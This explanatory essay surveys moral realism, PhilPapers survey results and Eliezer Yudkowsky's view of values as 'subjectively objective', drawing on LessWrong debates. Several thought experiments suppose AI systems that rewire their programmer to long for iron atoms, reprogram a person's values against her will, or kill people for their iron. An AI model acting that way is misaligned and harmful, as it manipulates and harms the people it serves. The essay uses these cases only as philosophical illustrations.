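# Subjectively objective values and moral realism: do the two positions really disagree?

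## What does a moral realist claim?

Roughly, a moral realist thinks that some acts really are wrong and that anyone who denies this is mistaken. Moral realism is one of the main positions in metaethics, the study of what people are doing when they call an act right or wrong, whether such statements can be true, and what would make them true. Ethics proper is the study of which acts are in fact wrong.

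The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that moral claims are true or false by a fixed standard, which stays the same when our opinions change but would not interest most possible minds. Yudkowsky calls such values "subjectively objective". In January and February 2010, readers of LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, argued over the view. Some readers call it moral realism, others call it relativism, and others think the choice of label is empty. Who is right depends on what a realist has to claim, and philosophers have used "realism" for several different claims.

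### The main positions

*Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) gives the plainest definition. A realist holds that people who make moral judgements are trying to report facts, and that some of those facts exist, so some moral judgements are true. The table applies the main positions to torturing a person for fun, which nearly everyone agrees is wrong.

| Position | What its holder believes | What its holder would say about torture for fun |
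|---|---|---|
| Cognitivism | Moral statements are true or false. | "'Torture for fun is wrong' is either true or false, like 'Paris is in France'." |
| Non-cognitivism | Moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. | "When I call it wrong I am voicing my horror." |
| Error theory | Moral statements try to state facts, but the facts do not exist. | "I hate torture, but nothing in the world is wrong, torture included." |
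| Subjectivism | A moral statement reports the speaker's own attitudes. | "It is wrong, which means that I disapprove of it, and I do." |
| Relativism | Moral claims are true only relative to a standard, and standards vary between people or groups. | "It is wrong by our standard. By the standard of a people who admired cruelty it might not be." |
| Minimal realism | Cognitivism is correct, and some substantive moral statements are true. | "It is true that torture for fun is wrong." |
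| Robust realism | Some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, and they give every agent reasons, whatever the agent wants. | "It would be wrong even if everyone approved, and a torturer who loves it still has a reason to stop." |

The easiest version of non-cognitivism to grasp is that of the British philosopher A. J. Ayer, who proposed in 1936 that "Stealing money is wrong" works like "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that people also use moral sentences in questions, conditionals and arguments ("if stealing is wrong, then so is helping a thief"), just as they do with "the cat is brown", and a bare exclamation does not fit in those places. The error theorist avoids this problem by accepting that moral sentences are meant to state facts, but thinks that nothing makes them true. Similarly, an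 atheist agrees that a believer who says "God loves you" means to state a fact, but thinks that the world lacks whatever would make it true.

Subjectivists and relativists are cognitivists, and they normally think that some moral statements are true. A subjectivist who disapproves of torture therefore counts as a minimal realist, which is one reason many philosophers want "realism" to mean more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism reserves "robust" for realists who add that moral facts are objective. The last row of the table also adds a claim about reasons, because David Enoch, who calls his position robust realism, and others with similar views also seek truths about what everyone has reason to do.

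Minimal realism can require even less than that. According to minimalism about truth, to call a claim true is only to repeat it. Anyone willing to say "murdering children for fun is wrong" can then add "and that is true" without claiming anything more. Sayre-McCord's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026) concedes that this may make realism too easy, since a non-cognitivist could say the same words.

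### Truths that do not depend on anyone's stance

A truth is stance-independent if it does not hold because of anyone's attitudes, whether those people actually have or those they would have under ideal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a diamond that consists of carbon and is worth $1,000. Its composition is stance-independent, since everyone would be wrong if they came to believe that it was not carbon. Its price depends on people's attitudes, since the diamond would be worth $2,000 if everyone came to believe that it was.

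A believer in stance-independence holds that the wrongness of torture doesn't depend on a verdict, such as the torturer's approval, the public's, or that of a perfectly informed judge. Describing this as "independent of minds" would be too loose. Most people would say torture is wrong because of what the victim feels, and feelings are in minds. A believer in stance-independence can agree, because the victim's pain is part of what people are judging and would be there whatever they concluded.

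Stance-independence is a much stronger claim than the claim that people can be mistaken about their own values. Suppose a man is sure that he values revenge, gets it, and discovers that he never cared about it. His earlier belief was false, but it was false because of a fact about him. Similarly, a jeweller who values the diamond at $200 has made an error, although the correct price depends on what people will pay. A sophisticated subjectivist can also say that "wrong" means "what I would disapprove of if I knew all the facts and had thought them through". On that view, a whole society could be mistaken today about slavery or the treatment of animals, but the error would be about what people would disapprove of, so the truth would still depend on an idealised stance. A realist who believes in stance-independence thinks that even idealised approval would not make an act right.

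Dancy (2011) points out in *Moral realism* that an act does not become right because everybody agrees that it is, just as a bomb does not become safe because everybody agrees that it is.

Realists also differ over what kind of fact a moral fact is. Naturalist realists think that moral facts are natural facts, or at least fit among the facts that science recognises; the wrongness of torture might consist in the suffering it causes. Non-naturalist realists think that wrongness is a further property that scientific terms cannot describe. G. E. Moore gave the classic argument for non-naturalism in 1903. He argued that for any natural property offered as a definition of "good", such as pleasantness, a person who fully understands the words can still sensibly ask whether something with that property is good. By contrast, nobody who understands "triangle" can sensibly ask whether a triangle has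 three sides. Moore concluded that "good" does not refer to a natural property. Naturalists reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water is H2O, and it is. Two terms can refer to the same thing even if nobody can tell this from their meanings. With this reply, naturalists avoid Moore's quick refutation, but they still have to say which natural property goodness is.

Naturalism does not imply stance-independence. The theory that goodness is whatever a person approves of is naturalistic, since approval is an ordinary psychological event, but it makes goodness depend on a stance.

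Constructivists stand between these camps. They think moral truths express commitments we already have, seen from a suitable standpoint such as that of an impartial spectator or a fully rational agent. A constructivist might say that torture for fun is wrong because no one could endorse it from that standpoint. Some philosophers count this as a form of realism, while others think it changes the subject, and they disagree over stance-independence.

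### Six claims under one name

The philosopher Crispin Wright wrote in 1992 that someone who declares herself a realist has probably "accomplished little more than to clear her throat". Someone who calls herself a moral realist could be making any of at least six claims.

1. Some moral statements are true.
2. Their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes, real or idealised.
3. The same moral truths concern every agent.
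4. They have authority over every agent: they give even an agent who does not care about them a reason to comply.
5. Sufficiently informed minds would converge on them.
6. Even our best reflection could miss them.

People often confuse claims 2 and 3, although either can be true without the other. Someone who thinks that different duties attach to different social castes, and that this is just how the universe is, accepts claim 2 but rejects claim 3. The reverse is true of someone who thinks that the reactions of one ideal observer settle what is right for everybody, since this single standard for all agents rests on an attitude. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats relativism as the opposite of absolutism, the view that moral truth is not relative to any person or group, rather than as the opposite of objectivism. According to the same entry, many psychological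 studies meant to test whether ordinary people think morality is objective in fact tested whether they think it is absolute.

Claim 4 goes beyond claim 3. A country's tax law applies to a resident who despises it, and a court can correctly find that the resident broke it. But the resident may or may not have a reason to obey it apart from fear of the fine. Someone who accepts claim 4 thinks there is always such a reason to do what morality requires. Authority in this sense means that people have reasons to act, even if they aren't motivated to. A severely depressed woman may see that she ought to help a friend, and have good reason to, but feel no motivation to do it.

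Claim 5 is a prediction about minds. If we add that those minds would also act on what they agreed on, we get what people in this debate call strong moral realism. Convergence would not establish claim 2, since creatures might end up with the same values simply because their brains are similar. Claim 2 does not establish convergence either, since a truth that depends on nobody's attitudes might be impossible to discover.

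Claims 5 and 6 are in tension. Realists often want moral facts to be objective and also want some assurance that we can know them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a tension between these aims, because if moral facts do not depend on our mental activity, all of us could get them wrong. A realist can hold both claims by saying that human reflection, even at its best, falls short of the informed minds in claim 5. But then convergence among those minds gives little assurance that we can know the moral facts.

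Realists differ on which of these claims realism requires. Sayre-McCord requires only claim 1 and the cognitivism it presupposes. This is a choice about how to define the word, and he could still accept the other five claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on realism notes that some accounts add independence from human thought and practice, and leaves open whether moral facts might have "some entanglement, of the right kind" with human nature. Dancy, by contrast, includes claims 2 and 6 in his description of realism, on which even careful and honest thought does not guarantee the right answer.

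Peter Railton is a naturalist who accepts claim 1. In his 1986 account, a person's good is roughly what a fully informed version of that person would want for them, and moral rightness is what would be rational if everyone's good counted equally. The truth of moral claims therefore depends partly on what people would want if they were fully informed. This puts claim 2 in doubt on the strict definition of stance-independence, although Railton regards facts about such wants as objective facts about people. He gives up claim 4, because he thinks someone whose aims morality does not serve may have no reason to be moral, even though their immoral acts are still wrong.

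Russ Shafer-Landau and David Enoch are non-naturalists and accept much more of the list. Both think that moral truths are independent of our commitments and set the standard for them, which gives claims 1 and 2. This also leaves room for claim 6, since a commitment can always fall short of a standard it did not create. Both also defend moral truths that concern everyone and give reasons regardless of desire, as claims 3 and 4 require. Claim 6 is only about what is possible, and Enoch does not think that we are in fact hopelessly mistaken, because if cooperation and social bonds really are valuable, it is no coincidence that evolution left us valuing them. Neither philosopher needs claim 5. Its best-known defender is probably Michael Smith, who argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that moral claims are true only if fully rational people would converge in what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia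 of Philosophy lists Smith with the constructivists, so a strict defender of claim 2 might not call him a realist.

### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, has twice asked professional philosophers, "moral realism or moral anti-realism?" In November 2009, 525 of 931 philosophers (56.4%) accepted or leaned toward realism, 258 (27.7%) accepted or leaned toward anti-realism, and 148 (15.9%) gave another answer (PhilPapers, *Preliminary Survey results*). The philosopher Toby Ord cited this survey in the LessWrong debate a few months later. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 62.1% chose realism and 26.1% chose anti-realism in the 2020 survey.

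Part of the rise from 56.4% to 62.1% comes from changes in method. The 2020 survey went to a much wider group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed it, and the headline percentages leave out people who skipped the question. When Bourget and Chalmers compared similar departments and counted answers in the same way, support for realism rose from 56.4% to 59.9%. Among people who answered both times, it rose from 54.9% to 56.4%.

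Specialists in metaethics did not differ from other philosophers on realism by a statistically significant margin, according to Bourget and Chalmers' full list of such differences. They did differ on the details, as these shares of respondents who picked one of the named options show.

| Answer | Metaethics specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitivism | 83.0% | 76.8% |
| Non-naturalism | 39.2% | 28.5% |
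| Constructivism | 18.3% | 24.8% |
| Expressivism (a form of non-cognitivism) | 16.3% | 11.3% |

So specialists are keener than their colleagues on non-naturalism, the most demanding kind of realism, and also on one of realism's main rivals.

The broad question offered two labels and no definitions, so the answers don't show which of the six claims a respondent had in mind. A more detailed question in the 2020 survey gives some idea of the spread. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports 31.6% for naturalist realism, 26.6% for non-naturalism, 20.8% for constructivism, 10.6% for expressivism and 5.3% for error theory, with multiple answers allowed. About 52% chose a single answer that was plainly realist (naturalist realism or non-naturalism), while nearly 62% chose realism alone on the broad question. The groups who answered the two questions were not identical, but the most likely explanation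 for the gap is that a fair number of constructivists call themselves realists.

The answers on cognitivism also suggest that some respondents use the terms differently from the encyclopedias. Realism entails cognitivism, so the two should correlate strongly, yet a post on the economics site Econlib (2010) noted that the correlation in the 2009 data was only 0.57. In 2020 it was 0.60. A perfect correlation was never likely, since error theorists and subjectivists are cognitivists without being realists in the robust sense. But if every realist were a cognitivist, the 2020 shares would allow a correlation of about 0.84 on a simple yes-or-no count. The survey's finer scale, which separates "accept" from "lean toward", would lower that figure somewhat. Differences in how respondents use the terms probably explain some of the remaining gap.

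The result also depends on who is asked. Philosophers with doctorates from the United States leaned a little toward realism, while those with European doctorates leaned a little away from it. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge a strong analytic and English-language bias in both the questions and the respondents, and they do not offer the figures as evidence that realism is true. Where specialists differ from everyone else, the data cannot show whether studying metaethics changed their minds or whether people who already held those views were more likely to study it.

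## What does it mean to call values "subjectively objective"?

Yudkowsky arrived at the phrase by comparing values to probabilities. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008), he argues that a probability exists only in a mind, but that the person who holds it can't change it by wishing. He thinks values are similar, in that our sense of right and wrong comes from our brains, but we can't make something right by deciding that it is.

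### The comparison with probability

Suppose a box holds two coins that look the same. One lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. A stranger takes out a coin at random and is about to toss it. Ann knows only this, so she should think the two coins equally likely and give heads a probability of 50%.

Ben knows what Ann knows, but he has also seen the stranger toss this coin twice and get heads both times. Two heads in a row are nine times as likely from the first coin (0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625) as from the second (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625). Ben should therefore be 90% sure that the stranger has the first coin. His probability of heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, which is 70%.

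Ann and Ben give different answers, and neither has made a mistake. The coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, so each answer reflects what that person knows. In this sense, probability is subjective.

But Ben can't choose his number. If someone offered him an even £10 bet on tails, then on his evidence he would lose £4 on average by accepting. A pill that convinced him that tails was 70% likely would make him accept the bet, but it wouldn't make tails any more likely. Yudkowsky's rough test is that something is subjective if you can change it by thinking differently, and objective if nothing you do inside your head can change it. By that test, the probability is objective from Ben's point of view.

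Yudkowsky's own example is harder, because the two people in it differ in their priors, the assumptions they start with before seeing any evidence. A lottery sells 100 million tickets, and a man's prior gives his ticket a 90% chance of winning. His beliefs may be consistent, and he would reject your figure of one in 100 million for the same reason you would reject his. You could agree that 90% follows from his prior without agreeing that the ticket has a 90% chance of winning, or that his estimate is as good as yours.

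Yudkowsky takes the same attitude to values. His usual example of an alien mind is a paperclip maximiser, an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist. We can agree that its aims imply killing everyone for their iron without agreeing that this would be right, or that its aims are as good as ours.

### Where the comparison weakens

Shared evidence tends to bring probabilities together. Suppose Carl, for no good reason, starts out 99% sure that the stranger drew the coin that favours tails. His probability of heads is 25.5%, against Ann's 50%. They then watch 20 tosses together, which give 15 heads and 5 tails. Each head triples the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail divides those odds by three, so the 20 tosses multiply both people's odds by 3^10, or 59,049. Ann is now 99.998% sure that the coin favours heads, and Carl is 99.8% sure. For the next toss, they give heads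 probabilities of 75.0% and 74.9%.

This doesn't always happen. If Carl had given the truth no chance, the tosses would not have changed his mind. Someone who expected every pattern to reverse might take 15 heads as a sign that tails were coming. Yudkowsky similarly notes that we use our priors to interpret the results of our bets. Still, people with bad priors tend to lose money when the coin lands. He accepts that some priors are better than others because they give more probability to what happens, even if we can't tell in advance which ones they are.

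Values need not converge in this way. A doctor and a paperclip maximiser could agree on exactly how many lives a drug would save and still disagree about whether a factory should make the drug or paperclips. If the world filled with paperclips, the doctor would consider it a disaster and the maximiser a success. No later event would show either of them to be wrong, as the run of heads did for Carl.

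The comparison supports only part of Yudkowsky's view of values. It shows that a standard can exist in a mind without being open to choice, but not that one set of values can be more accurate than another, the way one prior can be more accurate than another. Yudkowsky doesn't expect all minds to converge on the same values, though he expects a good deal of agreement among humans because their brains are alike.

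### A fixed question

Yudkowsky set out his view of morality in a series of posts in 2008 that culminated in *The Meaning of Right*. His main example is a train heading toward a child. We should press a button because it pulls a string, which flips a switch, which stops the train, and we should stop the train so that the child lives. If someone asks why the child should live, we may have no further consequence to point to.

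Yudkowsky thinks that "right" stands for a very long list of considerations, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. When we ask whether an act is right, we are asking how well it does by that list. This is a definite question, although nobody could write out the whole list.

He illustrates how such a property can be real by imagining a person whose brain automatically sorts groups of objects by the remainder when their number is divided by five. She can't count, but 17 apples and 2 apples look alike to her in a way she can't explain. She would be wrong to think this likeness was a physical property of the apples, like electric charge. Even so, 17 does leave a remainder of 2, and she would be mistaken to think it was 3.

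The answer to the question is also fixed. Suppose someone slips Yudkowsky a pill that makes him want to kill people. He says that killing would still be wrong, and that although he might do it, something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky explains this with two calculators. One computes 2 + 3. The other computes what it will itself display when someone types "2 + 3". If a fault makes the first display 6, it is wrong, because 2 + 3 is still 5. Whatever the second displays is correct, because its own display is what it was computing. If "right" meant "whatever I want", we would be like the second calculator, but he thinks we are like the first.

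His evidence is our reaction to a hypothetical powerful AI whose goal is to give its programmer what he wants. In his example, the AI scores 20 points for supplying 20 units of something the programmer wants weakly, and 60 points for supplying 30 units of something he wants strongly. Its best plan might be to alter the programmer so that he longs for iron atoms, and then make lots of iron. Most of us would call that a disaster, although one commenter wrote that they wouldn't mind being "blissed out by iron atoms".

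Another commenter pointed out that people do sometimes change their desires to make them easier to satisfy, as when they learn to live simply. A third replied that such people keep their ultimate aims and change only what they want as a means to them. That is plausible for someone who gives up luxuries to gain peace of mind, but the general claim would be hard to test.

### Premises we can't see

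Yudkowsky thinks we constantly use the list without being able to inspect it, much as we use our neurons without being able to map them. A person can therefore be wrong about what is right. He uses the same idea to answer Moore's argument against defining "good". Even if we had the whole list on paper, we could still wonder whether it was a list of what is right, because we couldn't see that it matched what our own brains were doing. This is close to the naturalists' reply about water and H2O.

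The list must also allow for changes of mind. Toby Ord suggested a summary of the view: "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected it. On his account, the claim means that X answers the question of what will save people, let them have more fun, and so on, and is not about what he himself would do.

Ord then asked about a woman, Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's pleasure if she heard certain arguments. He wanted to know whether her question about what she should do concerns her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that it includes both her present aim and her readiness to respond to arguments, and that "should" normally refers to where the arguments would lead her. His view and Ord's summary therefore reach the same verdict in Mary's case, but on Ord's summary the verdict is true because of how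 Mary would behave, while on Yudkowsky's view it is true because of which acts produce the most pleasure.

This means that a starting point and the ways of revising it stay fixed, while current opinions can change. Yudkowsky also concedes that the same arguments, heard in a different order, might lead a person to settle on different values. In that case the starting point might not determine a single answer. He treats deciding how to handle such cases as a further moral judgement, which we would have to make from the same starting point. His account explains why what is right doesn't change with our wishes, but it doesn't guarantee that every moral question has exactly one answer.

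### Judging a standard by using it

Checking our moral standards raises an old problem about justification. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) begins with the question of why Yudkowsky believes the Sun will rise tomorrow. It has risen on thousands of days, but that is a good reason only if the future will be like the past. Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation of what we have seen, doesn't avoid the problem if he trusts it because it has worked before, since that also assumes the future will be like the past. He concludes, according to the summary in *Rationality Reading Group* (2016), that we have to examine our ways of thinking with the minds we already have, because we can't step outside them.

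Yudkowsky says the same about morality. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), he argues that a mind with no knowledge of morality would have no reason to prefer one way of looking for it over another. It couldn't even reject the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says" (an example from *The Meaning of Right*), so anyone who rejects that rule already knows something about morality.

We can still reject some of our moral feelings on this view. Yudkowsky imagines a man who finds interracial marriage disgusting and treats his disgust as a moral intuition. The man can weigh his disgust against another part of his standard, the thought that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent, and conclude that the disgust should count for nothing.

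An obvious objection is that this is circular, since a paperclip maximiser's standard would also pass its own test. Yudkowsky admits the loop and says nobody can avoid one. This is a good answer to someone who doubts morality but trusts science, because the justification for believing that the Sun will rise is also circular. It is less useful against someone who asks why our loop deserves more respect than the maximiser's. Yudkowsky would say that "deserves" is one of our own evaluative words, and that our values do deserve more by the standard behind it. That is true on his account, but it would give the maximiser no reason to change its mind.

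An agent has to use its own standard even when deciding whether to keep, revise or abandon that standard, because it has no other to use. A drug might replace the standard, but the agent wouldn't have reasoned its way to the new one.

The standard is independent of the agent in that it isn't about the agent's opinions. Yudkowsky gives the example of his pleasure in an elegant mathematical proof. If someone rewired his brain so that he got the same feeling from proofs with lots of vowels, those proofs would be no more elegant than before. Likewise, coming to approve of an act doesn't make it any better by our moral standard.

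### Physical facts and logical facts

If some moral claims are true, something has to make them true. In a 2010 LessWrong thread, *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he knew, only physical events, logical implications and mixtures of the two can make a claim true. For example, it is a physical fact that a table has a heap of two apples and a heap of three on it. It is a logical fact that two times three is six, because this follows from the premises of arithmetic. The claim that the sizes of the two heaps multiply to six is a mixture, and it is true even though the six is not a physical object on the table.

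Yudkowsky applies this to morality in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012). Three people come across a pie at the same moment, on land that nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it, while Yancy thinks they should each have a third. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. The physical facts are that there are three people and one pie, and that none of them helped make it. The logical fact is that fairness, applied to that situation, gives each of them a third.

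Zaire could complain that Yudkowsky has defined fairness to suit himself. Yudkowsky replies that the premises identify the subject we are discussing. Similarly, a mathematician who says that no two numbers have the same successor is making clear what she means by numbers. The third person, Xannon, thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's ideas about what is fair. Yudkowsky objects that fairness can't just be whatever people think is fair, because they need some idea of fairness before they can have opinions about it.

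On this account, people who disagree about what is fair may be doing one of three things.

- They may share premises and reason badly from them.
- They may have the physical facts wrong, for instance by thinking that there are two pies.
- They may be using "fair" for different things, in which case they want different outcomes and have no shared question to settle.

In complicated cases it can be hard to tell which of these is happening. Yudkowsky puts our quarrel with the Babyeaters, an alien species he invented, in the third group.

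Yudkowsky's argument that rightness is logical starts from a familiar objection to basing morality on God's commands. Most people think that killing babies would be wrong even if God ordered it. He extends the objection to basing morality on any physical object. If the moral law were written on a stone tablet, someone could carve new words on it, but killing babies would still be wrong. Since no physical change could make it right, he concludes that its wrongness is logical.

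The tablet argument's conclusion follows only if every truth is physical, logical or a mixture of the two. A non-naturalist such as Enoch could agree about the tablet but say that the wrongness of killing babies is a further kind of truth, which holds whatever the physical world is like. The argument gives no reason to rule this out. Yudkowsky rules it out because he thinks physics and logic are all there is.

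Others doubted that moral thinking has much in common with logic. In *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), the LessWrong writer Wei Dai pointed out that once we have checked a proof in a consistent system, we needn't worry that someone will prove the opposite, whereas people constantly overturn moral arguments with other moral arguments. Yudkowsky can answer that a question may have a definite answer even if we have no method for finding it, as with the remainders that the woman sees but can't calculate. But we know that division by five is a definite procedure. We don't know that about our moral premises, and Dai's point is a reason to doubt it.

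A commenter raised a related worry in another 2010 thread, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. They were unsure which moral premises to accept, as well as what followed from them. Yudkowsky called this "just more logical uncertainty", because we have further standards for choosing between premises and don't yet know what those standards imply. This reply works only if the further standards are definite enough to settle the choice.

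The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci raised a different objection in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013). He agreed that moral reasoning is a kind of applied logic but denied that morality is logical "all the way down", because human nature supplies the premises. Yudkowsky agrees that human nature explains why we care about these premises, but says this fact about humans isn't part of what makes it right to save a baby.

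### How Yudkowsky labels himself

In the 2010 threads, Yudkowsky said that he preferred "cognitivism" to "realism". He thought "realism" could mean either that moral questions are well formed and have true answers, which he accepts, or that morality is a mysterious stuff that compels every agent to obey, which he rejects. "Cognitivist" is accurate, but it also covers error theorists. Unlike them, Yudkowsky thinks that saving a child really is right, which makes him a minimal realist.

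Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to call himself a relativist. In 2008, the commenter Allan Crossman argued that the label fitted because Yudkowsky had no objective way to show that one agent's list was more correct than another's. In 2010, another commenter, komponisto, called the theory relativist because it referred to particular agents, namely humans. Yudkowsky replied that a relativist would have to say that eating babies would be right if we wanted to, and he doesn't say that. His reason for saving children is that they should live, be happy and have fun, which makes no reference to what humans want. This answers komponisto better than it answers Crossman, who asked how anyone could choose between two lists without already relying on one of them.

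In 2011, Yudkowsky said that the closest match to his view he had found in academic philosophy was "moral functionalism" or "analytical descriptivism". The philosopher Frank Jackson, who holds this position, thinks that moral words refer to whatever ordinary properties best fit our shared moral beliefs, once debate and reflection have improved those beliefs. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky added that saying logic makes moral claims true is not anti-realism.

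In another comment, he called his metaethics "real and objective, just not universal", and said that fixed computations are "at least halfway real". It is "not universal" in that he doesn't think every mind would care whether an act is wrong. He still thinks moral judgements apply beyond humans, and would say that a paperclip maximiser acts wrongly when it kills people for their iron.

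## How can "right" have a fixed meaning if we supplied it?

Yudkowsky thinks "right" stands for a long list of considerations, and that this list is ours because of how our brains work. He also thinks what is right doesn't depend on what anyone wants. These claims seem to conflict, because if our brains supplied the standard, changing our brains should change what is right. If he can't hold both, moral truths on his view are not stance-independent.

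### How people can fix a word without fixing the facts

In lectures in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke explained how a word can keep its reference when we talk about situations that never happened. His best-known example is water, which people named long before they knew that it was H2O. If the lakes had held some other clear, drinkable liquid, then on Kripke's account they would have contained no water. Our word "water" refers to H2O even when we describe a world where nobody has ever seen any.

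Kripke called a term of this kind a rigid designator, meaning that it picks out the same thing in every possible situation. "The liquid in the lakes" isn't rigid, since it picks out H2O in our world and the other liquid in the imagined one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* explains that if two rigid designators name the same thing, they could not have named different things, even if people had to discover that they name the same thing. Kripke's example is Hesperus and Phosphorus, old names for Venus as it appears in the evening and in the morning. Astronomers needed observations to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but the two could not have been different planets, because both are Venus.

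He also discussed the metre, which people once defined as the length of a particular metal bar kept near Paris. The bar fixed the reference of "metre", meaning that it settled which length the word picks out. But the word names the length and not the bar. If someone had heated the bar on the day of the definition, it would have been slightly longer than a metre. Similarly, although people chose the unit, Mount Everest would still be about 8,849 metres tall if nobody had ever thought of the metre.

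### The murder pill

"Right" could work in the same way if it names one particular standard, as "metre" names one particular length. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with the word "sexy". We could treat sexiness as depending on both the judge and the person being judged, so that the answer changes with the judge. Or we could use the word for one specific taste, which he labels Sexiness_20934, so that the answer depends only on the person being judged. He uses "right" for one specific standard, so whether an act is right doesn't depend on who is judging.

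This is why Yudkowsky says that killing would still be wrong if a pill made him want to kill. Arbital, a reference site where he published much of his later writing, has a similar example in *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*. Someone offers a man a pill that would make him think it right to murder 12-year-olds in secret. If his opinions determined what is right, he could reason that he would become a murderer but the murders would be fine, so the pill would do no harm. Nearly everyone thinks he should refuse it.

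On this view, giving the pill to everyone makes no difference. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Tom McCabe imagined that the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" had reprogrammed everybody, including the victims, to like murder. He asked whether a powerful AI that served human values should change people back, stop them by force, or create more humans to allow more murders. Another commenter wanted the AI to change everyone back, and declined to take murder-lovers' moral arguments seriously. McCabe replied that a person born in 1800 could have dismissed every argument against slavery the same way.

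Under a fixed standard, therefore, we must be able to learn that slavery is wrong, but taking a pill that makes us believe murder is right must not count as learning. Toby Ord asked whether a woman whose values change meant something different by "should" before the change, or was mistaken either before or after it. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on what changed her values. If she responded to something that her standard already counted as a good reason, such as a new fact, she has made moral progress and still means the same thing by "should". If an AI reprogrammed her brain against her will, something other than "should" now directs her actions.

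This gives the expected answer about both slavery and the pill. But it relies on distinguishing good reasons from tampering, and Yudkowsky admits that this distinction is also a moral judgement. Minds with a different standard might make it differently.

The standard can still take account of what people want. If a pill made everyone love turnips, serving turnips would become kinder. Our standard already counts people's enjoyment, so the pill would change the circumstances but not the standard.

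### Who is speaking, and about whom

A moral verdict might change with the speaker or with the people the speaker is describing. The table separates these possibilities, using the question of whether it is right to eat babies. The aliens are Yudkowsky's Babyeaters, who think that good people eat their young. They have their own word, which a computer would translate as "right".

| | The situation contains humans | The situation contains Babyeaters |
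|---|---|---|
| **A human asks whether eating babies is "right"** | No | No |
| **A Babyeater asks the same, using its own word** | Yes | Yes |

Each speaker gives the same answer throughout. A human who talks about the Babyeaters' planet still applies the human standard, just as a human surveyor would measure its mountains in metres. The answers differ between rows because the two speakers have attached their words to different standards.

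If "right" meant "whatever the people in the situation approve of", both speakers would say no about humans and yes about Babyeaters. The answers in the table would then differ within each row and match between rows.

The murder pill case belongs in the top row because we are describing the people who took it, using our word "right." Murder is still not right after they take the pill. If humans had always loved murder, they would have had a different word, and their case would belong in a separate row.

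Yudkowsky wouldn't describe the bottom row by saying that eating babies is right for Babyeaters. In the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), a reader said he thought his own moral system was the best he had found, but would have believed the same of any other system he held. Yudkowsky replied that the reader would instead have believed the other system was "frooter". That belief would have been correct, but being frooter isn't the same as being better. Whether the human and the Babyeater have anything left to disagree about is a further question, which philosophers often approach through a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth.

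### What the word means and what fixed it

In 2011, the philosopher Richard Chappell summarized Yudkowsky's view for LessWrong readers using the same tools. On his reading, two things are true when someone calls an act right.

- "Right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are goods such as life, happiness and freedom.
- The word has this meaning because X, Y and Z are what the speaker values, or would value on some suitable idealisation.

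The speaker's values help explain why "right" means what it does, but they aren't part of its meaning, just as the metal bar near Paris isn't part of the meaning of "meter". Chappell added that if he had the desires of a serial killer, he would speak a slightly different language. His sentence "Murder is right!" would then be true, but it wouldn't mean what it means now.

A commenter in *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* illustrated the same structure with an AI. Programmers could give the AI a moral standard that never mentions humans, and it would apply that standard without referring to human values. But to decide which standard to program, the programmers would have to look at their own brains.

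Yudkowsky dislikes the comparison with Kripke. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he says that someone who thinks of geometry on hearing the word "numbers" has made no error and has just attached the sound to something else. He wants to talk about fairness, whatever anyone calls it, and thinks that talk of designation adds a needless step. Nobody shares a pie because of a word, but we can ask the question without mentioning words. There are countless possible standards, and it isn't obvious what distinguishes fairness from the rest apart from our caring about it.

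Chappell objected that a properly objective account of morality should give our preferences no role, not even in settling what "right" refers to. Another reader answered that no account could meet this demand, because minds like ours are the only place anyone could find information about morality. Chappell replied that this was no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to error theory. If morality requires a standard outside us and there isn't one, he would conclude that nothing is right or wrong.

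### Is this relativism under another name?

Some readers accepted that "right" is rigid and still called Yudkowsky a relativist. One of them, in the *Strong moral realism* thread, took the lesson of his post "No License To Be Human" to be that changing humans wouldn't change what is right, and agreed with it. But they objected that he could have singled out many other standards. They thought he had looked at human brains, liked what he found there, and called it "right".

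Another commenter explained the charge by comparing two uses of the word "morality". A relativist uses it for any standard that would move the agents who hold it, once they have reflected. Yudkowsky uses it only for the standard that in fact moves humans, which other relativists would call "the morality that humans in fact have". If this is correct, he and the relativist could agree about everything except how to use the word.

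Yudkowsky replies that facts about humans explain why we care about saving a baby but don't justify saving it. He says he would be a relativist if he thought those facts helped make the rescue right.

Two other commenters developed this into an argument against relativism. One suggested that a relativist is really an absolutist with a single rule, which is to do whatever your species collectively thinks moral. The other agreed, and asked why any absolutist would choose that rule. This is a good question, because someone who follows the rule has to approve of the Babyeaters eating babies, and most of us don't.

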